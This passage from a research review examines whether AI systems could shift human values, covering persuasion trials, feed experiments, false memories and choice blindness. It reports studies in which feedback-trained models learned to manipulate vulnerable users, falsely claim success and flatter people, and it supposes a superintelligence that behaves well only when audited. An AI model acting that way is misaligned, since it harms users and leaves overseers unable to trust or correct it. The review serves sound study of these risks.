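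Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many things affect an election and advertising is an ordinary form of persuasion even when AI produces it. Covert foreign campaigns have done badly too. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. But OpenAI could only report the operations it had caught, and a successful one might be harder to find.

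Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, describes a test in which Yale researchers used Facebook advertisements to offer people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. The advertisements went to 8,000 people, of whom 73 exchanged at least two rounds of messages. Most people ignore most advertisements, so this doesn't show that the other 7,927 would refuse to discuss politics with an assistant they already used.

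*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, separates two stages of persuasion, getting people to see a message and persuading them once they have seen it. In experiments with 10,417 people, language models were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once voters had seen the message, but the difficulty was getting enough voters to see it.

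Linch worries about superhuman persuasion but takes the same gap seriously, rating AI systems between expert and peak human level in the laboratory but only between the median person and the median professional in the real world. One reason for the lower rating is that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models at about the usual rate for office work. If the models were already as good as professionals at much of the job, one would expect adoption to be very rapid, as it has been among software engineers.

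Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the gap most directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states joined the study after using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

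| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of the question, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Rise in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

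The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden persuader had few chances to influence its users, even though the researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday talk about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40 per cent of users still never encountered basic income.

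Lack of exposure only partly explains why the hidden arguments had so little effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments shifted the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the AI more than twice as many chances to make these arguments were no more persuaded than the rest. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing, which counts against the idea that small influences add up. But users averaged only two or three conversations mentioning basic income, so this was a weak test of what years of influence might do.

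Users with the hidden persuader also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. During the trial, though, they used it about as much as everyone else.

A superintelligence might have many more chances to influence people than the chatbot in this experiment, which could mention basic income only once in a relevant session, and only in passing. Within three weeks, two changes to the service nearly doubled the share of users the chatbot had reached, so whoever runs a platform has some control over what people discuss there. Values also come up far more often than any single policy, because people draw on them when they choose a job, plan a holiday or argue with their children. But Velez and colleagues point out that steering people in a general political direction would alter answers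 on many topics and give auditors more chances to notice, and the same would presumably be true of steering their values.

The experiment also included a short test in which the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot during the first four weeks. A version that presented social media favourably shifted their attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than a balanced version did, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when users discuss the subject on which the chatbot is slanted.

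*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that could also influence a person's allies and nearly everything they see online, so that avoiding it might be impossible. Such an AI would have little trouble getting people's attention. The difficulty of reaching people is a limit of today's persuaders and the markets they work in. People's indifference to a passing remark may be a limit of human minds, but a superintelligence could do more to persuade them than write 54 words on a subject they hadn't asked about.

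### Societies adapt, given time

People also protect one another. Sperber and colleagues expect groups of vigilant individuals to develop shared ways of checking information, and societies have done so with advertising rules, libel laws and a free press. According to Huxiu's summary of his view, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan notes that each new communication technology has brought similar alarm, much of which proved exaggerated.

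People already show signs of adapting to AI. Velez and colleagues cite two studies from autumn 2026, one finding that language models that seem politically biased persuade people less, and the other that a brief lesson about AI helps people resist its political persuasion. Independent auditors could also send a chatbot the same questions every month and look for a new slant, since hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in its answers. Developers can help too, since Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

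Societies adapted to newspapers, radio and television over decades, and the people using those media to influence them had only human abilities. A superintelligence might change its methods faster than regulators or ordinary users could learn to recognise them. It might also behave well whenever it detected an audit. Rival AIs could help expose it, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* warns that they might not be in a position to catch each other's lies.

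Adaptation also requires somebody to object, and people whose values have changed may see nothing to object to. Societies therefore do offer protection, but only if they adapt quickly enough and enough people remain outside the influence. A superintelligence could put both conditions in doubt.

### The result that would count most against the resistance view

The resistance view would be seriously weakened if ordinary use of an AI changed people's value priorities and the change lasted. A convincing experiment would resemble the one by Velez and colleagues but continue for a year or more, without paying people to keep talking to the AI. The researchers would randomly choose which value the AI favoured for each user and measure the results with Schwartz's questionnaire instead of questions about a policy. They would then switch the influence off and repeat the questionnaire a year later.

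If an AI system secretly changed people's priorities, and they kept the new ones and acted on them even at some disadvantage to themselves, it would show that neither vigilance nor the pull of settled views had protected them. This would most weaken the case that values are hard to rewrite if the people were middle-aged and had cared strongly about the original values. Few ethics committees would approve an experiment that secretly tried to change people's values. But a company could create a similar comparison by accident if it gave a new version of its assistant to some users a year before others.

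## The case that AI would change values without anyone intending it

A company could change its users' values while trying only to please them. Suppose an assistant gets better ratings when its answers put people at ease. The resident who wants to save the forest asks it about cheap flights, a new patio and a bigger car. Each time, the assistant offers reassurance and leaves out the environmental harm. After several years, the resident cares less about nature, though neither the company nor the assistant intended that.

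People who hold the side-effect view expect this kind of thing to happen widely, for the following reasons:

1. Developers train and select AI systems using signals from users, such as clicks, ratings and renewed subscriptions.
2. Those signals depend on the users' state of mind, including what they value.
3. AI systems affect their users' state of mind.
4. A system can therefore raise its score by changing its users as well as by serving them, and training strengthens whatever raises the score.
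5. Companies that give up the extra score lose customers to companies that don't.

The first three premises are hard to deny. The argument depends mainly on whether changing people gets a system a higher score than serving them as they are, and on whether competition makes this better or worse. The argument doesn't require a superintelligence, although a more capable system would find more ways to raise its score.

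### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Most methods of aligning AI with people's wishes assume that those wishes stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person is always in some cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they judge outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule that gives a score to whatever the AI does. The AI's action can move the person into a different cognitive state, and the person then scores the next action by a different rule. Over H steps, the total is

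total score = R₀(a₀) + R₁(a₁) + … + R_{H−1}(a_{H−1})

where aₜ is the AI's action at step t and Rₜ is the reward function the person has at that step. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are in effect maximising this total, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The scores for doing nothing come from the appendix, which describes a second case with the same mathematics.

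| Bob's state when the AI acts | Score for showing the content | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

If the AI always does nothing, it collects 10 points a step, or 10H over H steps. If it always shows the content, it loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Steps (H) | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
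|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that looks three or more steps ahead will convert Bob, even though converting him isn't one of its goals. It only adds up his scores, and his later enthusiasm outweighs his early dislike. An AI that looks only one or two steps ahead will leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. This suggests that people would drift towards values that are easy for an AI to satisfy, such as wanting amusing videos rather than a restored wetland.

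Carroll and colleagues argue that the converted Bob's delight doesn't prove the AI right, because the arithmetic assumes that the scores of two different selves can be added as if they were on one scale. The original Bob also couldn't protect himself by scoring the content at −10,000, because the converted Bob could raise his own score in response.

In the second case in the appendix, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she welcomes the nudges once she has more energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer. So an incentive to change people is not necessarily an incentive to harm them. It isn't always an incentive to change their values either, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods, and Bob may just have acquired a false belief.

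### Serving people as they were

One remedy is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them. This works if the developers learn those preferences while Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to lose interest, it will draw him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every year may not help, because an AI that has kept him a conspiracy theorist will get the same answer.

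They measure influence against how the person would have changed if the AI had done nothing, so even keeping someone the same can count as influence. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns that a user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought and keeps encouraging those patterns, although the user would otherwise have come to question them. Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

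Making the AI short-sighted would protect Bob, but it would also remove the AI's incentive to avoid clickbait, which attracts readers at first but later reduces their trust in the site. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards for serving a person whose values change, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

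### Training on approval

Bob's scores are invented. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real language models would learn to manipulate people if trained on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down.

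In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to continue a harmful habit. When all users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training. The researchers then had only 2 per cent of users reward it. The model learned to recognise these users from personal details in the conversation and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy) showed no difference from the original model.

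The remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues made safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had another AI remove bad conversations from the data, which helped in some settings. In a flight-booking task where the booking tool kept failing, this filter stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

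These experiments support the claim that harmful influence can emerge without anyone asking for it, since nobody told the model to look for vulnerable people. They are weaker evidence about human values because the users were simulated, the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on exchanges of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse, as we would expect from the example of Bob.

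Companies have since trained models on the approval of real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it.

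In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained version earned 28 per cent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It was more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes repeatedly, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

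Meta's chatbot kept saying goodbye, which nobody at the company wanted. This is good evidence that training strengthens whatever earns approval, intended or not. But ending conversations early is far from skilled manipulation, and neither company measured whether users' values changed.

### When culture no longer depends on people

Chatbots could also affect people's values indirectly, by changing the culture from which people learn them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. They treat ideas, customs and values as competing variants, which until now have all needed people to adopt them and pass them on. Beneficial ones often spread because the communities that held them did well, and the most destructive ones usually disappeared when their communities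 failed.

AI could remove this safeguard, because AI systems can increasingly create, recommend and consume culture. Cultural variants might then spread because they are easy for AIs to understand and pass on. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is imperfect, since Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it fascinating.

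Another worry is that even if culture still had to appeal to people, AI could produce and test new variants of it much faster than societies learn which ones are harmful.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to bring AI into their culture willingly because it is cheap, it offers patience and affection that other people often can't, and avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage once everyone else uses it. Sharma and colleagues add that teams of humans and AIs might outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' work fits human values less well.

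In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but no longer steers society. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In the worse outcome, AIs sustain ideologies that would once have died out along with the people they harmed.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where disempowerment begins. It points out that people govern the economy and the state using values learned from their culture, so if culture changes those values, voters may no longer want to resist the other changes. The paper also asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics on a large scale, but it supports this with a work from 2014, which is too early to show much.

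The cultural argument plausibly explains how values could drift, but it doesn't measure drift. Its weakest step is the inference that what AIs produce will change what people care about. People ignore most advertisements, and they could ignore most AI-made culture too.

### How small shifts could add up

Drift of this kind would consist of many small effects, so its size depends on how quickly each one fades. The following calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an assistant shifts a person's value priorities by s standard deviations every day, and each shift fades with a half-life of h days. A fraction r = 0.5^(1/h) of the total then survives from one day to the next, and the total settles where the daily gain equals the daily loss:

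long-run shift = s / (1 − r)

With s = 0.02 and a half-life of 7 days, r is about 0.906 and the total settles near 0.21, which is a small effect. With a half-life of 90 days, r is about 0.992 and the total settles near 2.6. If this happened to everyone, the average person would end up beyond about 99.5 per cent of the original population. Half of that change would happen in about three months.

How much such shifts accumulate therefore depends on their half-life, and existing evidence about it is mixed. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the effect of slanted conversations about social media shrank by about 40 per cent in three weeks. If it kept fading at that rate, its half-life would be about a month, and daily shifts of 0.02 would level off near a total of 0.85. But that trial measured a shift in attitudes, and the change in active value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured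 had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. Shifts that brief would hardly accumulate.

A daily shift of 0.02 is also high by today's standards, because eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income moved people by only 0.034 in total. The formula assumes that each day's shift is in the same direction and as large as the first. An assistant that merely agreed with its users would push different people in different directions, and someone who had already changed a lot might start to resist.

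Some biases do grow with repetition, however. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which people's small errors in perceptual, emotional and social judgments grew over repeated interactions with an AI. The participants did not recognise how much the AI had contributed. The experiments did not test values, so it is unknown whether changes in values would grow in the same way.

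### Can competition, choice and design correct the drift?

Many people would expect society to notice the drift and correct it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the ways people resist, such as forming political movements or reacting against pressure. The public already argues about AI, and Jedlička thinks a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely.

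Users can also choose between products. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a second evolutionary process, in which people's preferences shape AI while AI shapes culture. OpenAI's experience is encouraging here, since it began withdrawing the sycophantic update three days after finishing the release.

Some evidence suggests that people can use AI more without changing what they want, at least from AI itself. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old description still fitted. However, participants saw their description before answering, which makes it easy to agree, and preferences about chatbots are much narrower than values.

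The main reply to these objections is that people correct only what they dislike. People noticed the change in GPT-4o because it was sudden and the model behaved strangely, but they might enjoy a slower change. After his conversion, Bob would choose the conspiracy channel over its rivals and might vote against anyone who tried to regulate it.

Competition could make things worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent while deceptive marketing rose by 14 per cent, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Real customers can check products and remember who cheated them, so the simulation probably overstates the problem for sales. It may be more realistic for values, since people can't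 undo a change in their priorities the way they can return a product.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, agree with Jedlička that people and institutions push back against new systems. But they point out that as all sides adjust, the result may be a bad arrangement that is hard to leave, even if every AI does exactly what its designers specified.

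Better design is the most promising answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how an AI affects all four over time, so that people's values develop without manipulation and in ways they endorse on reflection. An assistant built this way might notice that the resident's wish for reassurance about a flight conflicts with a longer-standing concern for nature, and mention the train as an alternative.

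Someone would have to decide which changes in values are acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training a model to promote users' wellbeing means choosing between what they want now and what they say they want after reflection. A company has less reason to pay for such training if it makes the product less popular.

Simpler fixes can backfire. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce empty flattery, just as planning ahead discourages clickbait. But an AI that plans ahead is also the kind that converts Bob, because converting him leaves him highly satisfied in the long term.

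## Attention and memory

In the model by Carroll and colleagues, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist as soon as an AI shows him conspiracy videos. They assumed this so they could study the AI's incentives, but real people may not change so easily. What people notice and remember does affect what they choose. The resident would probably speak up for the forest more readily after a week of owl photographs than after a week of news about rising rents. It is unclear whether such influences change what people value or only what they choose that day.

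### Looking and choosing

The longer people look at an option, the more likely they are to choose it. *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack et al., 2021) gives the example of a woman who has given up veal for moral reasons. At her favourite restaurant, she looks back and forth between the veal and the chicken on the menu. If the waiter asks for her order while she is looking at the veal, she may give in, though she might have chosen the chicken if asked a second or two later.

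A common explanation is the attentional drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options until the balance, x, tips far enough towards one of them, and partly discounts whichever option they aren't looking at. If a rising x favours the left-hand option, then at each moment

looking left: change in x = d × (L − θR) + noise

looking right: change in x = d × (θL − R) + noise

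L and R are the values the person places on the two options, d is the speed at which evidence builds up, and θ is the fraction of its value that an option keeps while the person looks away.

Suppose θ is 0.5. If the person values both options at 0.5, looking left pushes the balance left by 0.25d and looking right pushes it right by the same amount, so where they look can decide the choice. If they value the left option at 0.8 and the right at 0.2, looking left pushes the balance left by 0.7d, but looking right still pushes it left by 0.2d. Attention can therefore change the outcome of a close decision but only slow down a lopsided one. The values L and R stay the same throughout, so in this model attention changes the choice without changing the person's values.

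Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tested whether this works for moral questions. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable", while a camera tracked their eyes. In the main experiment, with 20 people, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a person had looked at the target for at least three-quarters of a second and at the other answer for at least a quarter of a second, the computer prompted them to decide. People chose the target 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. None of them noticed any link between their eye movements and the timing. In a repeat with 21 people, who could also answer before the prompt, the figure was 55 per cent.

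The true effect is probably smaller. In 16 per cent of trials, the person never looked at both answers for long enough, and the computer asked for a decision after three seconds. Pärnamets and colleagues left these trials out. But in many of them the person had stared at the answer they preferred, so leaving them out removed many trials in which people did not choose the target. When the excluded trials are counted, the share of trials in which people chose the target falls from 58 per cent to 54.

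Falandays and colleagues show how misleading it can be to exclude trials that ran out of time. In their replication, people chose the target 52 per cent of the time on moral questions that divided the public almost evenly. On other questions, where opinion was probably lopsided, they chose it 49 per cent of the time, which is no effect. Excluding the timed-out trials would have raised the second figure to 66 per cent.

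A small effect on close decisions remains, as the model predicts. Timing a question to a wavering resident's gaze might get them to sign a petition, but it would not make a committed conservationist indifferent to forests.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Social media feeds direct people's attention for years, and several teams have tested their influence by changing what randomly chosen users see. Academics working with Meta ran several such experiments during the 2020 American election. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that put the newest posts first. In another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook users less content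 from sources that shared their politics.

Other researchers have since run experiments without the platforms' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to test five algorithms that favoured constructive posts or reliable news. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to switch X's own algorithm on or off.

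| Experiment | Participants | Length of the change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: newest posts first | More than 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues: about a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down or up | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
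| Stray and colleagues: five alternative algorithms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between feelings for one's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues: X's algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative when switched on; no change when switched off |

(The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0, very cold, to 100, very warm.)

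The results probably differ partly because the 2020 experiments changed feeds bluntly. Putting the newest posts first showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms but less uncivil content on Facebook, and these changes could have offset one another. Piccardi and colleagues had a language model pick out only posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes harmful to democracy, such as support for political violence or contempt for the other party. Such posts made up about 11 per cent of an ordinary feed. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

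The effects are small but not negligible, since the gap in feelings between American parties has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. There is little sign that the effects build up over time. Stray and colleagues changed people's feeds for far longer than Piccardi's team did and found a slightly smaller effect, though the comparison is rough because their algorithms were different and could not alter what people saw on their phones. Stray's team suspects that the effect was stable and would neither grow nor shrink if the new feeds continued.

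The change in feelings also did not spread far. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news or wellbeing. They took their last survey while the altered feeds were still running, and Piccardi's team surveyed people the day after its altered feeds ended, so neither study shows whether the warmer feelings would last once people returned to the old feed.

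Before Gauthier's team ran its experiment, about a quarter of participants were using X's chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks became more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise problems that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. If the algorithm's influence depended on continued exposure, switching it off should have moved its existing users the other way, but it didn't.

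The likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by political activists, and some users began following conservative ones. Afterwards, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Users who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, which may also explain why the Meta experiment with a chronological feed found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed react differently from everyone else.

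A lasting effect of this kind could come from the list of accounts a person follows, even if the person changed little. If someone reset the list, the person's opinions might drift back. But few people ever reset it, so a system trying to influence them would gain a good deal from changing the list, which would keep directing their attention after the system had stopped.

None of the five experiments measured values. Warmth towards a party is an attitude to a group, and someone may rank crime higher because they now believe it is rising. The experiment on X's algorithm did not change partisanship or hostility between parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggested in a statement that such deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with the view that feeds change opinions without changing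 identities or values.

### Suggested memories

A person who is asked why they care about nature may well answer with a memory, such as building dens in the woods with a brother. If an AI could change that memory, it might weaken their reason for caring.

People remember an event partly by rebuilding it from fragments, general knowledge and things they have learned since, and they often can't tell which is which. A question that presupposes a false detail can therefore add that detail to the memory. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has demonstrated this effect since the 1970s, and has recently worked with researchers at MIT to test whether AI makes it worse.

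In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and had them answer questions about it. Five of the questions were misleading, including one that mentioned the robbers' car although they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered in a survey and others talked to a chatbot, which could confirm a wrong answer and elaborate on it. The chatbot produced nearly three times as many false memories as a control condition and about 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later, 36.8 per cent of responses in the chatbot group still reflected the false details, compared with about 29 per cent in the survey group.

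AI-edited pictures can also give people false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues showed people photographs, then later showed some of those people versions that an AI had edited or animated. Videos made from edited photographs roughly doubled the number of false recollections. The same group reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025) that a chatbot that slipped false details into a discussion of an article misled people more than a written summary with false details did.

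These experiments concern things the participants had little reason to care about. Forgetting how some robbers arrived did them no harm and didn't change their priorities. An older experiment is more relevant to values because it measured behaviour. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (2008), Elke Geraerts, Loftus and colleagues falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, though they had denied it at first. Those people ate fewer egg salad sandwiches than others, soon afterwards and four months later.

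So a false memory can change what someone likes and does for months. But a dislike of one food is much narrower than a value, and people may be especially quick to avoid food they associate with illness. No comparable experiment has tested whether a false memory of being miserable in the woods would make someone care less about nature.

People's existing commitments also influence which false memories they accept. In the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on legalising abortion, Gillian Murphy and colleagues showed voters news reports that included invented scandals about campaigners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Can Lead to False Memories*, voters were more likely to "remember" a scandal if it made the other side look bad. This suggests that false memories are better suited to strengthening the values people already have than to reversing them. An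 AI would probably find it easier to use them to deepen a society's divisions than to convert people to opposing values.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also misremember their own opinions. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

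Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden patch of glue pulled away a slip of paper, revealing reversed versions of two statements. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

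The results were striking:

- 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals.
- 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, in the judgment of three raters who did not know what that view had been.
- People who had chosen the most extreme rating, 1 or 9, still missed nearly a third of the reversals.

General principles were no harder to reverse than current issues, which matters because principles are closer to values. People were more likely to catch a change to a statement they had rated strongly, but those who considered their moral opinions strong were no better than others at catching changes. Political activists caught more changes to current issues than to general principles.

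Hall and colleagues told participants about the trick straight away, so the experiment could not show whether any change of opinion outlasted the conversation. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, looked for lasting changes a week later. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants marked their views on education, health care and the environment on a scale from 0 to 100. A tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers on the screen, while the others also had to explain them. Again, people corrected only about half of the altered answers.

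When people accepted an altered answer and only confirmed it, their own view shifted about 20 points towards it soon afterwards. When they also explained it, their view shifted about 30 points. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. Arguing for the new position made the shift larger, but people who talked for longer changed no more than those who were brief. In the first experiment, 41 per cent of the accepted altered answers were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original after a week, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered answers. In the second, the figures were 47 and 17 per cent.

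These figures exaggerate how easily views change because they leave out the altered answers people corrected, and people had felt less sure of the answers they didn't correct. The fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, since the tablet chose them at random. By that measure, altering an answer initially shifted the person's view by 12 or 13 points. A week later, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

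One objection is that people can only miss such changes if they had no real opinion to begin with. In a report published by Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, the Lund researchers reply that the new attitudes lasted. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because someone with no opinion might also stick with whichever answer they last gave. A better reply is that the same people's unaltered answers hardly moved during the week. They seem to have had fairly stable opinions that still changed when they saw a false record of them. But the change doesn't always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues swapped faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), and people's preferences shifted at first, but Strandberg's team reports that the effect had disappeared after a week.

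Strandberg and colleagues think people partly infer their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as they infer other people's. Someone who sees a record that they apparently supported a policy yesterday has some evidence that they support it. This inference would be reasonable if the record were accurate.

The same inference can affect memories of events. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and filled in a questionnaire about it. The researchers then secretly changed some of their answers. Most of the people who didn't notice later remembered the film in line with the changed answers.

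Hall's study of moral principles suggests that people would often accept a false record of their values. Strandberg and colleagues point out that little is known about what happens afterwards. It is unknown whether accepting such a record would make people more patriotic or less fair, or how long any change would last.

### With control of someone's feeds and records

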